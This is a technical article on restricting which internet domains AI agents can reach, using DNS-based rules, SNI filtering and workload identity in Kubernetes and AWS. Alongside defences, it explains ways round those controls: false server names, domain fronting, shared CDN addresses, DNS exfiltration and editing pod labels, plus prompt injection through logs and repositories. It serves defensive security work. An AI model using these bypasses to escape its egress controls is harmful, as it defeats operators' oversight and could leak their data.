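# Controlling which internet domains AI agents can reach: server-name inspection, workload identity and their limits

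## What the network can see of an agent's connection

An egress policy is a set of rules on the outside connections a workload may open. A workload is any program or group of programs that an operator runs as a unit. Egress policies are older than AI agents, but agents make them more pressing. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop until it has met a goal. One of its usual tools is a command line or code interpreter, which can open a connection to any host the surrounding network lets it reach. Policies commonly start with default deny, which blocks every destination except those the operator puts on an allowlist. People write allowlists in names, usually fully qualified domain names (FQDNs) such as api.example.com, but networks deliver packets by numeric address. That mismatch causes much of the difficulty in controlling egress, and most of the rest comes from the need to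 tell one workload's traffic from another's.

### Why an agent's outbound connections matter

An engineer can read an ordinary server program's code to work out which hosts it will contact, but this doesn't work for an agent. As Podala Narasimha argues in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a proposed security design for agents on shared clusters, an agent's behaviour depends on the model, the prompt and every piece of text that enters its context during a task. Coding agents also write new programs and run them within seconds. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, explains in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that an application can inspect an agent's tool calls before they run, but once a call has started a subprocess, the application can't see what that subprocess does. The team therefore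 wants controls underneath the application, where they cover every process however it started. A filter on the network path does too.

The Red Team is most concerned about indirect prompt injection, in which an adversary plants instructions in material that the agent will read. This material may be a code repository, a pull request, a file of project notes or an outside tool's reply. Podala Narasimha adds a case from operations work in which an attacker who controls one program writes a line into its log, and an agent that later reads the log treats the line as an instruction. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, which leaves them open to this kind of attack. Written safety instructions in that context do not enforce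 anything, because only the model interprets them and later text can override them.

An agent can also open an unwanted connection with no attacker involved. Podala Narasimha lists this as "benign failure", meaning harm caused by a model's error or a feedback loop. His example is an agent that keeps restarting a service when the fault is in a database elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to an agent that lacks a file or a tool and looks for it on hosts unrelated to its task. Default deny blocks that connection whether it results from malice or a mistake.

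NVIDIA's Red Team lists network egress control first among three mandatory controls, ahead of blocking file writes outside the agent's workspace and blocking changes to configuration files. A connection to an arbitrary host can give an intruder remote access to the machine, from which they can probe its defences and try to reach other systems. It also permits exfiltration, the movement of data to a party that should not have it. Developers' machines tend to hold access tokens, keys and private source code, often in the folder where the agent works. The team recommends narrow allowlists and manual approval of any other connection, but warns that people who face many approval requests start to approve them without reading them. In a cluster where agents run unattended, nobody is available to approve connections, which leaves default deny with an allowlist.

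The case for restricting agents' outbound connections rests more on practitioners' judgement than on measurement. NVIDIA appeals to its team's experience, and Podala Narasimha reports no attack-success figures. The argument is still fairly strong. An agent can usually cause serious harm only if it reads untrusted input, holds sensitive data or powers, and can communicate with outside systems or change them. Podala Narasimha takes this from the programmer Simon Willison and from Meta's "Agents Rule of Two". Few useful agents can give up untrusted input, and many need sensitive data, so external communication is often the easiest of these to cut.

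His threat model also assumes that once an injection has succeeded, the attacker has full control over what the agent does next. A defender who accepts this has to ask whether the agent's own program supplied each fact that a filter relies on.

### Two agents in one cluster

Suppose a company runs two agents. The repair agent fixes bugs and has to fetch source code from a code host, code.example.com. The ticket agent reads and summarizes customers' messages. It doesn't need the code host, and it is also more likely to encounter planted instructions because strangers write most of what it reads. The company wants a policy that lets the repair agent, but not the ticket agent, reach code.example.com.

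Both agents run on Kubernetes, open-source software that runs containers (programs packaged with the files they need) across a cluster of machines. The smallest unit that Kubernetes runs is a pod, which is one or more containers that share a network address. According to Kubernetes' *Services, Load Balancing, and Networking*, each pod's address is unique within the cluster, and the containers in a pod share a private network namespace. A network namespace is an operating system feature that gives a group of processes its own network interfaces, addresses and routes. The company gives each agent its own pod because two agents in one pod would share all of these, and no rule based on the pod's address could apply to only one of them.

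A label is a short key and value, such as "role: repair", on a pod or another object in the cluster. Policies refer to pods through selectors, which match everything that carries a given label. Kubernetes' *Labels and Selectors* explains that labels are not unique and that many objects normally carry the same one. A label therefore identifies a group, and it is only as trustworthy as the people and programs with permission to set it.

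A service account is a non-human account that gives a pod an identity in the cluster. The operator assigns one by naming it in the pod's specification, according to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*. If the specification doesn't name an account, the pod gets the default account of its namespace, which here means an administrative division of the cluster, not a network namespace. Two agents that use the same default account share one identity, so the company should give each agent its own account.

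By default, Kubernetes also places a short-lived signed token in the pod that the program can use to prove its identity to the cluster's control server or to an outside service that trusts the cluster. Podala Narasimha advises operators to switch the token off in sandboxes that run generated code, so that the code cannot steal it. The pod keeps its assigned account even without the token. This account is an example of workload identity, a name that the platform, not the program, gives to a running workload.

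### One request, step by step

The repair agent now fetches a repository over HTTPS, which is ordinary web traffic inside an encrypted TLS (Transport Layer Security) session. An observer on the path, perhaps in the network software of the agent's machine or in a firewall at the edge of the cluster, can see every packet but has no decryption keys.

To find the address for a name such as code.example.com, the program sends a DNS query to a resolver, which returns one or more IP addresses. If the exchange is unencrypted, the observer learns both the name and the addresses. The resolver ultimately gets those addresses from whoever administers the domain. The observer can't tell from a lookup whether a connection will follow, and a program can connect without a lookup if it already has an address from an earlier query or a file. Programs can also hide lookups by encrypting their queries to an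 outside resolver. NVIDIA recommends that operators limit DNS to designated resolvers, chiefly because queries can themselves carry data out. This restriction also keeps lookups where the operator can read them.

Next the program opens a TCP connection to one of the addresses, normally on port 443. The observer sees the source and destination addresses and two port numbers, but no domain name. The program chooses the destination address but gains nothing by misstating it, because the packets go wherever that address leads. The platform assigned the source address to the pod, so it is the first information in the sequence that helps identify the caller. It stops being useful for this once a device on the way out applies source NAT, which replaces it with another address, often one that many pods share.

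TLS runs over a TCP connection, which has to be open before the first TLS message can be sent. A filter that decides by the server name in that message must therefore let the connection open before it can decide.

That first message is the ClientHello. According to Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), the current text of the standard, it contains a random value, the protocol versions and ciphers that the client offers, material for agreeing on keys, and extensions. One extension carries the server name indication (SNI), the host name that the client wants to reach. Several sites often share one network address, so the server needs this name to choose the right certificate. The SNI is readable text in an ordinary ClientHello. It has an advantage over the DNS query for filtering, because the name arrives inside the connection that the filter has to allow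 or block.

*Transport Layer Security (TLS) Extensions* (Eastlake, 2011) specifies that the server-name field contains the server's fully qualified DNS name "as understood by the client". The standard recommends that clients send the name but does not require it. It also forbids literal IP addresses in the field, so a program that connects by IP address has nothing to put there. Some connections will therefore carry no name, and a default-deny filter should drop them. A server that does not recognise the name may abort the handshake or continue. If the server's certificate does not match the name the client expected, the client application is supposed to detect this and decide whether to proceed.

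That arrangement suits a web browser, which makes the check to protect its own user. It suits egress control much less well, because the client may be the program that the defender distrusts. The SNI is a claim by the client. It may not match the machine at the other end (a false SNI), or it may name one site while the encrypted request asks for another at the same provider (domain fronting). The field may also stop being readable. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, call it perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted. Their extension, Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), encrypts the real server name and shows the network only a provider's public name.

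The server replies with a ServerHello, from which both sides can work out shared keys, and then sends its certificate. In the certificate, an authority that the client trusts confirms that a given public key belongs to a given name. The server also has to prove that it holds the matching private key. This is much better evidence of the destination's name than the SNI, because the client doesn't produce it. Older versions of TLS sent the certificate in plain text, so a filter could compare it with the name in the ClientHello. TLS 1.3 encrypts every handshake message after the ServerHello, including the certificate, so an observer can no longer see the one item that could have confirmed the name the client gave.

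Finally, the program sends the request itself, which includes the path of the repository, the access credentials and any data the agent sends along. The observer can read none of this, but can still see the traffic's timing, direction and approximate size. TLS does not hide the length of data, though Rescorla notes that the endpoints can add padding to obscure it. The observer can tell a large download from a large upload, but a short query can look the same as a short upload that contains a stolen key. In most cases, therefore, permission to reach a domain is also permission to send data to it.

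### Why a list of addresses is not enough

Since the program can misstate the name but cannot usefully misstate the address, an operator might prefer to filter by address alone. Kubernetes has a built-in object for this, the NetworkPolicy. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod may open any outbound connection until an egress policy selects it. After that, it may open only the connections allowed by the policies that select it, and one policy cannot block what another allows. For the two agents, the company would write one policy that selects every pod in the namespace and allows no egress. This default-deny policy also cuts off DNS, so a second policy has to let the pods reach the cluster's resolver. A third would select pods with the label "role: repair" and allow port 443 at the code host's addresses.

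On the source side this works well. The rule follows the label, so the ticket agent gets no access, whichever machine its pod runs on and whatever address the pod has that day. (The cluster needs a network plugin that enforces such policies, and the guarantee extends only to TCP, UDP and SCTP. Whether a default-deny policy also stops ICMP, the protocol behind "ping", depends on the plugin.)

A NetworkPolicy cannot identify a destination by domain name. It can only describe one as a set of pods, a set of namespaces or a block of IP addresses. Kubernetes also lists everything related to TLS as outside what a NetworkPolicy can do, so the policy cannot match the SNI either. The company would have to look up the addresses of code.example.com, copy them into the policy and keep them up to date. Podala Narasimha considers address rules insufficient for external services because clients find these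 services by name, and the addresses behind the names change. When the code host moves to a new address, the repair agent cannot reach it until somebody edits the policy. Until then, the policy also still allows the old address, which the cloud provider may have given to another customer.

A large service may also have many addresses at once. According to Podala Narasimha, Google's name-based policy for its managed Kubernetes service handles at most 50 resolved addresses per name. An operator dealing with such a service may be tempted to allow the provider's whole published address range, which would also allow connections to every other customer in that range.

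Even a correct list of allowed IP addresses can let an agent reach unapproved sites when sites share an address. Rescorla and colleagues point out that many TLS servers host several domains on one IP address, and that separate sites may sit behind a common provider, such as a reverse proxy that receives requests for them. If code.example.com sits behind such a provider, a rule that allows its address also allows every other site the provider serves there, which could include one that an attacker has set up. The filter can't tell these sites apart by address alone. Rescorla and colleagues write that in these environments the SNI remains the main explicit sign of which server a client wants.

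Address rules remain useful when addresses are stable and belong to one service. The large cloud providers sell private connections to some of their services, including the endpoints agents use to call a language model. An allowlist can then contain a private address that no unrelated site shares. Public code hosts are rarely available this way, and for such destinations the operator needs rules based on domain names. Support for these rules varies. According to Podala Narasimha's comparison from late 2026, Microsoft's and Google's managed Kubernetes services have built-in name-based egress rules. Amazon's standard network plugin has none, so its customers have to add other networking software or send the traffic through a proxy.

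### The two questions

Every system that tries to enforce the company's rule has to determine the destination's name and which workload is connecting to it.

A system can try to identify the domain an agent is connecting to in several ways. It can record the DNS answers a pod receives and treat later connections to those addresses as connections to the name the pod looked up, but other domains may share those addresses. It can read the SNI, but must then decide how far to trust it. It can require the program to ask a proxy for the destination by name, so that the proxy can look up the address and the program no longer chooses it. Or it can decrypt the session and read the request, which requires holding keys to everything the agent sends.

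The second question is attribution, or which workload opened a given connection. An ordinary HTTPS request to a code host carries no trace of the pod's service account, so the system needs another way to link the packets to the pod. The source address can identify the pod if it is read close to the pod, before any source NAT, and if the system has an up-to-date record of which pod holds which address. The record needs to be up to date because Kubernetes describes pod addresses as ephemeral and unpredictable. Even close to the pod, this method fails for pods that an operator has put directly on the host machine's network, because they use the machine's own address and most network plugins treat their traffic as the machine's. Other designs give each workload a certificate to present to a gateway, or give each sandbox its own filter, so that only one workload's traffic can reach that filter.

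A control may identify the site being contacted without identifying the agent, or the reverse. Suppose the company replaces the NetworkPolicy with a firewall at the edge of the cluster, after source NAT. The firewall reads "code.example.com" in a ClientHello and finds the name on its allowlist, but both agents' connections arrive from the same address, so it can only admit both or refuse both. The NetworkPolicy has the opposite defect, since it can distinguish the repair agent from the ticket agent but not the code host from other sites at the same address. Using both would be a partial solution. The policy would keep the ticket agent away from the code host's addresses, and the firewall would refuse connections that name any other site, but someone would still have to maintain the list of addresses by hand.

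## Cilium in the Kubernetes Agent Sandbox: domain rules from DNS answers

Cilium maintains such a list of addresses by reading the DNS answers that pods receive. It is open-source networking software that operators install as a cluster's network plugin, and its policies can name an outside destination by domain. Agent Sandbox is a Kubernetes project for running untrusted programs, including code that language models write, in isolated pods. Its worked demonstration *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* applies Cilium to almost the same problem as that of the repair agent and the ticket agent.

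### The demonstration

The demonstration runs on Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's managed Kubernetes service. It has two sandboxes, each in its own pod. One pod has the label "demo.identity: team-a" and corresponds to the repair agent. The other has the label "demo.identity: team-b" and corresponds to the ticket agent. In each sandbox, the tester uses git to clone a small public repository from github.com.

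Two policies are in force at the start. The DNS policy lets both sandboxes query the cluster's resolver. On its own, it would block all their other outbound traffic, because Cilium puts a pod into default deny for outbound traffic as soon as any egress rule selects it. The GitHub policy lets only pods with the team-a label connect to github.com on port 443.

In phase one, the clone in team-a succeeds. The team-b sandbox receives an address for github.com from the resolver, but Cilium drops its packets to port 443 and the clone times out. In phase two, the operator adds a GitHub policy for team-b and retries the clone, which succeeds. The operator changes nothing inside the sandbox between attempts, so the new policy must be why the second attempt succeeds.

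The demonstration includes a script that repeats these checks and reports an error if any result differs, so other operators can reproduce them on their own clusters. The checks use a cooperative program, though, because Git looks up github.com, connects to the address it gets and sends the true name in the TLS handshake. They show that Cilium can apply a domain rule to one pod and not its neighbour, but not how well the rule holds against a program that tries to bypass it.

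These policies don't apply to container image downloads, because the host machine, not the pod, downloads the image. A sandbox can therefore start under default deny, but an operator who wants to restrict where images come from needs a separate control.

### From a DNS answer to an allowed address

Cilium runs a DNS proxy on each machine in the cluster. Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies* explains how the proxy lets the network enforce rules based on domain names. Suppose the team-a sandbox looks up github.com. The proxy receives the query before the cluster's resolver does and checks the name against the DNS policy. If the policy doesn't permit the name, the proxy refuses the query. Otherwise it forwards the query and, when the answer arrives, records the addresses for that name before the sandbox uses them. It also records the answer's time to live (TTL), the period for which the answer is valid.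 Cilium then adds the addresses to those that the GitHub policy allows.

When the sandbox opens its connection, Cilium's data plane, which runs in the operating system's kernel and handles each packet, decides whether to allow it. It checks the sending pod's identity, the destination address and the port. The packet contains no domain name, so the data plane relies entirely on the earlier DNS answer to match the address to github.com. Without the DNS policy, Cilium would have no recorded addresses, and even team-a's clone would fail.

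According to a 2024 edition of Cilium's *Layer 3 Examples*, Cilium generates an address-based rule for every domain rule, and domain rules share all the limitations of address-based ones. Domain rules save operators from maintaining a NetworkPolicy's address list by hand, but the network still can't distinguish between sites that share an address.

Each Cilium instance pools the DNS answers received by all the pods it manages on a machine. If a policy lets a pod connect to a domain, the pod can use any address in the pooled answers for that domain. This helps with large services, which may return different addresses to successive queries. Team-a's lookup of github.com does not give team-b access, because no policy in phase one lets team-b connect to github.com.

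The method also handles very large services poorly. *CFP-28427*, a design proposal by Cilium developers Callendrello and Wicki (2024), describes how names such as those of Amazon's S3 storage service return a large and constantly changing set of addresses, which used up memory and made Cilium keep reassigning identities. They proposed labelling each address with the domain rule that had returned it, so that a policy could refer to one label however many addresses carried it.

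An operator can write a domain rule for an exact name or for a pattern. Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies* tests both in a small example. With a rule for api.github.com, a pod could reach that host, but a connection to support.github.com timed out. With the pattern *.github.com instead, the pod could reach support.github.com and gist.github.com but not github.com itself, because the pattern requires something before .github.com. For its demonstration, Agent Sandbox suggests widening the rule to *.github.com if a clone unexpectedly fails. The operator would have to keep the exact name as well, and would also be opening GitHub's other subdomains, including gist.github.com, where users publish text.

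### Labels, service accounts and who can change them

The two sandboxes also run under different service accounts, as Kubernetes' design encourages, but these accounts do not affect the decision. Cilium builds each pod's security identity from its labels, and both GitHub policies match the demo.identity label. Agent Sandbox notes that an operator could delete both accounts without changing any result. The project keeps them because separate accounts are good practice and because GKE can link a service account to a Google Cloud identity if a sandbox later needs cloud access, such as reading a storage bucket. A sandbox therefore has separate identities for the network and for cloud services, and nothing ensures that they match. If somebody gives a pod team-a's label and team-b's account, Cilium treats it as team-a.

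That is a choice in the demonstration's policies, since Cilium can also restrict traffic by service account. NVD's *CVE-2023-39347*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in how Cilium did this. When somebody updated a pod, Cilium used the labels they supplied to select the pod's policies, so anyone able to edit a pod's labels could make Cilium apply the wrong policies, including those based on service accounts or namespaces. Recorded Future's *CVE-2023-39347*, from a security company's database, adds that an attacker could disable all the affected policies by supplying the name of an account or namespace that did not exist. Cilium's developers fixed the flaw in versions 1.14.2, 1.13.7 and 1.12.14. Even with the fix, Cilium by design lets anyone with permission to change an ordinary label such as demo.identity change the pod's network access.

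Code inside the sandbox poses the least risk here. It could change its own label only through the Kubernetes API, and the demonstration gives the sandboxes no token for that. According to Cilium's *Threat Model*, limits on source addresses also stop a pod from sending traffic under another pod's identity. This protection fails if a program gains administrator rights on the underlying machine, because it can then turn off Cilium's enforcement there or send traffic that appears to come from a pod with any identity. Pods that use the host machine's own network are exempt from the pod policies even without such a break-in.

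The larger risk comes from people and automated programs that can change objects in the cluster. An operator should prevent them from editing labels on running pods or creating pods with the team-a label, and from doing the same to the Sandbox objects from which pods inherit their labels. Permission to write policies matters just as much, since a single new policy admitted team-b in phase two. Cilium warns that anyone who can edit its internal identity records can tamper with pod identities, and that anyone who can delete policies can remove enforcement. It recommends granting narrow permissions through Kubernetes' role-based access control (RBAC) and automating review of the API request log.

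Some agents have legitimate access to the Kubernetes API because their job is to operate the cluster. For these, Podala Narasimha recommends read-only permissions by default and an admission policy, a check that the Kubernetes API server applies to each proposed change before accepting it. His example rejects changes by agents in their own namespace, but it covers only Deployments and StatefulSets, two kinds of object that create pods. To protect network labels, an operator would have to extend it to pods and Sandbox objects.

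### Two sites at one address

Suppose the code host, code.example.com, is behind a content delivery network (CDN), a provider that receives requests for many customers' websites at shared addresses. The CDN uses the address 198.51.100.7 for both code.example.com and files.example.net, an unrelated site where anyone can upload files. The company's policy allows the repair agent to connect only to code.example.com.

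The repair agent looks up the code host, and Cilium adds 198.51.100.7 to the addresses that the agent's pod may reach. If a program in that pod then connects to files.example.net, its packets have the same source, destination address and port as packets for the code host, so the data plane allows them. A DNS rule that refuses lookups of files.example.net does not prevent this, because the pod already has the address from its permitted lookup. In *Sandlock*, a paper about a sandbox for agents' code on developers' machines, Wang and Zheng (2026) similarly warn that a model with permission to call OpenAI's API can also call endpoints under an attacker's control through the same allowed address.

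Shared addresses can also break the separation between the two agents. If the company lets the ticket agent reach its help desk at help.example.org, and the CDN also serves that site at 198.51.100.7, the ticket agent can reach the code host even though no policy permits it. This could not happen in phase one of the demonstration, where team-b had no permitted outside destination. Most real agents have at least one, even if it is only the service that runs their language model.

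Cilium can narrow the gap by also checking the SNI. According to Cilium's *Layer 4 Policies*, a rule for outbound traffic can list the server names that a pod may use in TLS handshakes, if the operator has enabled Cilium's application-layer proxy. The documentation's example allows only one.one.one.one. When a program tries to reach cilium.io, it opens a TCP connection and sends its ClientHello, and Cilium then resets the connection. In the CDN example, a rule that lists only code.example.com would block an ordinary request for files.example.net.

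The operator has to put the domain condition and the server-name condition in the same rule, because Cilium allows a connection that satisfies any one egress rule. A server-name rule without a destination, like the one in the documentation's example, allows a connection to any address if the ClientHello carries the permitted name, so it would give little protection against a false SNI. With both conditions in one rule, the destination must also be an address that DNS returned for code.example.com, and a false SNI can only lead to other sites at that address. Cilium's documentation puts server names in the part of a rule that sets ports, and a domain rule may contain that part, so the two should combine. The documentation has no example of this combination, so an operator should test it on the installed version before relying on it.

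Even the combined rule does not stop domain fronting, in which the encrypted request is for a different site on the same CDN. Preventing this requires either decrypting the traffic or using a CDN provider that rejects such requests.

### Weak points of the DNS step

A program can send data out of the cluster in a DNS query, even if Cilium blocks every other connection from the pod. The program chooses the name to look up and can put data in it, and the cluster's resolver forwards queries for unfamiliar names to servers that the domain's administrator controls. The policies in Cilium's introductory guide leave this channel open because they permit lookups of all names and restrict only the connections that follow.

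The countermeasure is to permit lookups only of names the pod may also connect to. Cilium's proxy then refuses other queries before they reach the resolver. In the demonstration, team-b could look up github.com in phase one but could not connect to it. A stricter version would give each sandbox its own DNS rule alongside its own connection rule. Exact names are safer than patterns because a rule for *.example.com accepts any text in place of the asterisk, although those queries go only to the servers responsible for example.com. According to Cilium, the proxy checks only the name in a query, not other fields such as the query type.

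Strict DNS rules can also break ordinary programs. Many pods first look up a name with the cluster's own suffix attached, and then by itself. The proxy refuses the longer name if no rule permits it. Some common container images, such as those based on Alpine Linux, treat the refusal as a complete failure and never try the name without the suffix. Cilium has a setting that makes the proxy answer "no such name" instead, so that these programs go on to try the shorter name. This may help explain why operators leave lookups unrestricted.

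Domain rules also depend on accurate DNS answers. If a policy lets a pod query a resolver that an attacker controls, and Cilium records that resolver's answers, the attacker can map a permitted name to any address. The Cilium project therefore strongly recommends intercepting only DNS traffic bound for the cluster's own resolver. A default-deny policy should block DNS traffic to other resolvers.

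A resolver that works correctly can still return an unsafe address, because it passes on whatever the domain's administrator has published. A permitted name might resolve to a private address inside the company's network, where a database or an administration page may be listening. According to the 2024 edition of Cilium's *Layer 3 Examples*, domain rules behave like address rules, which do not apply to traffic between two pods that Cilium manages. A permitted name should therefore not open a route to another such pod, but private machines outside the cluster remain exposed.

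To protect internal hosts, the operator can add a rule that denies private address ranges. Cilium's *Deny Policies* states that deny rules take precedence over all allow rules, including those in ordinary Kubernetes policies, so the block applies whatever address DNS returns. If the agent needs a particular internal host, the operator has to leave that host out of the denied range.

A pod can also keep using an address after the DNS answer that supplied it expires, because Cilium respects the TTL but does not cut off connections that are still open at that point. If an answer is valid for sixty seconds, a connection opened in the last second can continue for hours, even if the domain's administrator has since withdrawn the address because someone has taken over the server. By default, Cilium retains at most 50 addresses per name for each pod, though the operator can change this limit. When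 a name exceeds the limit, Cilium discards the oldest addresses, except those that a connection is still using.

Short-lived sandboxes reduce this exposure because a pod's connections end with the pod. Podala Narasimha recommends a fresh sandbox for each session for a different reason, to stop one user's session from contaminating another's.

### Resolving names once

Wang and Zheng's sandbox, Sandlock, confines a program and its child processes on a Linux machine without containers or administrator rights. It handles DNS differently, looking up each permitted host name once at startup and accepting only the resulting addresses for as long as the program runs. When the program asks the kernel to open a connection, a supervising process intercepts the request and checks a copy of the destination address against the permitted ones. The supervisor then opens the connection itself, so the program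 can't substitute a different address after the check.

Pinning defeats DNS rebinding, an attack in which a domain's administrator changes its address after a security check has accepted the name. Attribution is also simpler than in Cilium because each supervisor handles requests only from its own sandbox, so it doesn't need a label that somebody could edit.

Pinning addresses also makes Sandlock less flexible. It cannot accept patterns such as *.github.com, because every permitted name must resolve to a known address at the start. If a service changes address while the program is running, Sandlock refuses the new address and still accepts the old one. That hardly matters for a command that finishes in seconds, which is the use Wang and Zheng have in mind, but it would be a bigger problem for a sandbox that runs for days. Pinning also preserves a bad first answer, so the resolver still has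 to be trustworthy when the sandbox starts.

Sandlock can filter HTTPS requests by host and path only if the program trusts the sandbox's own certificate authority, which lets a local proxy decrypt the session. Otherwise, Sandlock checks only the pinned address and port, so it cannot distinguish between sites that share an address. Wang and Zheng report ten tests of Sandlock's restrictions, all with the expected result. In the two that concerned network destinations, Sandlock blocked a host outside the allowlist and connected to one on it. Neither tested two sites at one address. The supervisor added about 35 microseconds to a message's round trip, which is too little to notice in calls to a language model, since these take at least a tenth of a second.

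### Google's and Amazon's domain policies

Google and Amazon both offer domain rules in their managed Kubernetes services, and both select pods by label, so permission to edit labels needs the same protection as in Cilium. Google's version is the FQDNNetworkPolicy, which GKE's Autopilot mode accepts in place of Cilium's own policies. According to Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies*, GKE rejects new connections to an address once the DNS record's TTL has passed but lets existing ones continue. If an FQDNNetworkPolicy and an ordinary NetworkPolicy both select a pod, traffic needs to satisfy only one of them, so a broad address rule can cancel out a narrow domain rule. AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (December 15, 2025) announced Amazon's version for Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS). Its domain rules work only on machines that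 EKS Auto Mode launches, so the gap that Podala Narasimha found in Amazon's standard plugin remains. Amazon does give administrators more control over other people's policies. EKS evaluates an administrator's "Admin tier" rules first, and a team cannot override them with a policy in its own namespace, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network policy capabilities*. An administrator can therefore block a destination for the whole cluster even if the ticket agent's team writes a policy that allows it.

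## AWS Network Firewall: reading the server name and checking it

AWS Network Firewall is a managed service for virtual private clouds (VPCs), the private networks that customers set up in Amazon Web Services' (AWS) cloud. It reads the SNI inside the connection, so it needs no list of addresses, unlike a Cilium domain rule, which relies on a DNS answer that arrived before the connection opened. However, the firewall by default depends on a name that the client wrote.

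Operators can add two checks on the server name that the client sends. TLS inspection compares the name with the server's certificate. According to AWS's *Document history for Amazon Network Firewall*, TLS inspection has covered outbound traffic in all the service's regions since December 2023. Resolved IP validation, which was added to the documentation on October 21, 2026, compares the destination address with the answers that the VPC's DNS resolver has returned.

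### The design for AgentCore agents

In April 2026 AWS published *Control which domains your AI agents can access*, a firewall design for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its managed service for running agents. AgentCore supplies a browser that an agent can control, a code interpreter that runs the agent's programs, and a runtime that hosts the agent. The design can put all three behind one firewall. AWS's main security argument for it is that it helps against prompt injection, because the firewall applies the same list of approved domains whatever instructions the agent has read.

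The browser runs in a private subnet, a part of the VPC whose machines have no public addresses. When it opens an HTTPS connection, the subnet's route table sends the packets to a NAT gateway, which replaces their source address and forwards them to the firewall. The firewall reads the SNI in the ClientHello and, if the name is on the allowlist, lets the traffic continue to the internet gateway, the VPC's exit. Replies bypass the firewall unless the operator gives the internet gateway a route that sends them through it, so AWS calls this route critical.

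The sample allowlist has six entries: .wikipedia.org, .stackoverflow.com, .docs.aws.amazon.com, .amazonaws.com, .pypi.org and .pythonhosted.org. The last two let the code interpreter install Python packages. An entry with a leading dot matches the domain itself and all its subdomains, unlike Cilium's pattern *.github.com, which doesn't match github.com.

An agent may need the entry .amazonaws.com to call Amazon's own services, but AWS warns that the entry also covers public storage buckets, API endpoints and function addresses hosted on AWS. Other customers run many of these, and those customers can include attackers. AWS recommends reaching its services through private VPC endpoints instead, and listing only the outside domains that the agents need.

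Content delivery networks create a similar problem. Pages on docs.aws.amazon.com load files from awsstatic.com and cloudfront.net, and AWS suggests adding such domains if an allowed page doesn't display fully. CloudFront is Amazon's CDN, and by default each customer's distribution gets a name under cloudfront.net, so allowing the whole domain would allow every customer's distribution. The operator should add only the exact host name that the page uses. In a separate post about egress controls, AWS advises operators to list the specific endpoints that agents need rather than open broad categories.

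### Where default deny comes from

The firewall policy in this design uses "strict order", in which the firewall evaluates rules in the order the operator sets. According to AWS's *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall*, an allowlist under strict order doesn't block unlisted traffic, so the policy's default action has to block it. Under "default action order", an allowlist of server names does block non-matching traffic of the same protocol. An operator who moves an allowlist from default action order to strict order could therefore lose default deny without changing any entries.

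The design's default action is "drop established". It lets the TCP handshake finish, then drops the connection unless a rule has allowed it. AWS warns against the stricter alternative, which drops the first TCP packet, because the client would then never send the ClientHello that the firewall needs to read.

On June 22, AWS (2026) changed the default action for new policies to one that applies only to traffic toward the server. The old default applied in both directions and could silently drop legitimate packets from the server, such as keep-alives and resets. The change doesn't affect the AgentCore design, which specifies its default action explicitly.

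AWS supplies a short test in which the browser visits two allowed sites, which should load, and two others, which should fail. Like Git in the Agent Sandbox demonstration, the browser sends the true name of each site, so the test confirms that the list is active but not that it would stop a client that sends a false name. Rule changes take a few minutes to reach the firewall, so the operator should wait for it to report that it is in sync before testing.

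The firewall's alert log records blocked connections, and its flow log records metadata such as addresses and ports. The alert log helps distinguish a firewall block from a refusal by the website. An HTTP 403 error from an allowed domain usually means the site has detected a bot.

Companies with several VPCs often route traffic from all of them through one shared firewall. By default, the firewall applies domain lists only to traffic from its own VPC's address range, so traffic from the other VPCs bypasses the domain filter. To cover those VPCs, the operator has to add their address ranges to a setting called HOME_NET.

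### Which agent opened the connection

The NAT gateway comes before the firewall, so every connection reaches the firewall with the gateway's address. If the repair agent and the ticket agent used the same gateway, the firewall could not distinguish between them.

The logs have the same gap. The example alert record in AWS's *Troubleshooting TLS inspection* contains a connection's source address, source port and protocol. In the AgentCore design, that source address would be the gateway's, so an investigator would need records from the agent's side of the gateway to identify the agent.

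AWS says its design lets companies that serve many customers set domain policies for each customer, or even each execution, but the published route does not provide this by itself. To apply such policies, an operator could place the firewall before the NAT gateway, where it would see the original addresses, or give each group of agents its own gateway.

Even an original address may be shared by several agents. According to AWS, AgentCore agents with identical subnets and security groups (sets of address and port rules attached to an interface) share network interfaces. The company would therefore have to give its two agents different subnets or security groups to write separate source-address rules for them. For Kubernetes pods, AWS offers container associations, which update firewall rules as the pods' addresses change.

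### The server name is the client's claim

With a plain domain list, the firewall checks the SNI in HTTPS traffic. In unencrypted HTTP traffic, it checks the Host header, the line of a web request that names the site. According to AWS's documentation, the firewall uses these names, not the IP address, and does not pause a connection to do its own DNS lookup.

A connection with a false SNI therefore passes the list check even when it leads to an unrelated server. A plain SNI list works well when an agent tries to reach the wrong site through a normal client, but it is weak against hostile code that the agent has been tricked into running.

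AWS presents SNI filtering as only the first of several layers of defence. The April design acknowledges that manipulated names could bypass the filter, and it suggests adding DNS filtering or address rules for critical blocked destinations. Address rules help only when the operator already knows which addresses to block.

AWS's Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall controls which domain names the machines in a VPC can look up. Its primary use, according to AWS's *Using DNS Firewall to filter outbound DNS traffic*, is to prevent exfiltration through DNS queries. An operator can block known bad domains and allow the rest, or allow only trusted domains. Allowing only trusted domains closes most of the DNS channel that Cilium's introductory policies leave open. The firewall can also look for signs of DNS tunnelling, in which a program uses lookups to carry data, as AWS's *How Resolver DNS Firewall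 works* describes. This works only if the firewall recognises a query as suspicious, so an allowlist protects more reliably when the agent needs only a few names.

AWS uses DNS Firewall in a sample platform for coding agents. According to AWS's *Network architecture*, an operator can run the firewall's allowlist in observation mode, which logs lookups of domains not on the list, or in enforcement mode, which blocks them. Operators can use observation mode to learn which domains an agent needs before they turn on enforcement.

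A DNS filter doesn't cover connections made without a DNS lookup. In June 2026, before AWS introduced its address check, the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod found that a connection with a false SNI could still get past an SNI list combined with DNS Firewall, because Network Firewall did not compare the name with the address.

### Comparing the name with DNS answers

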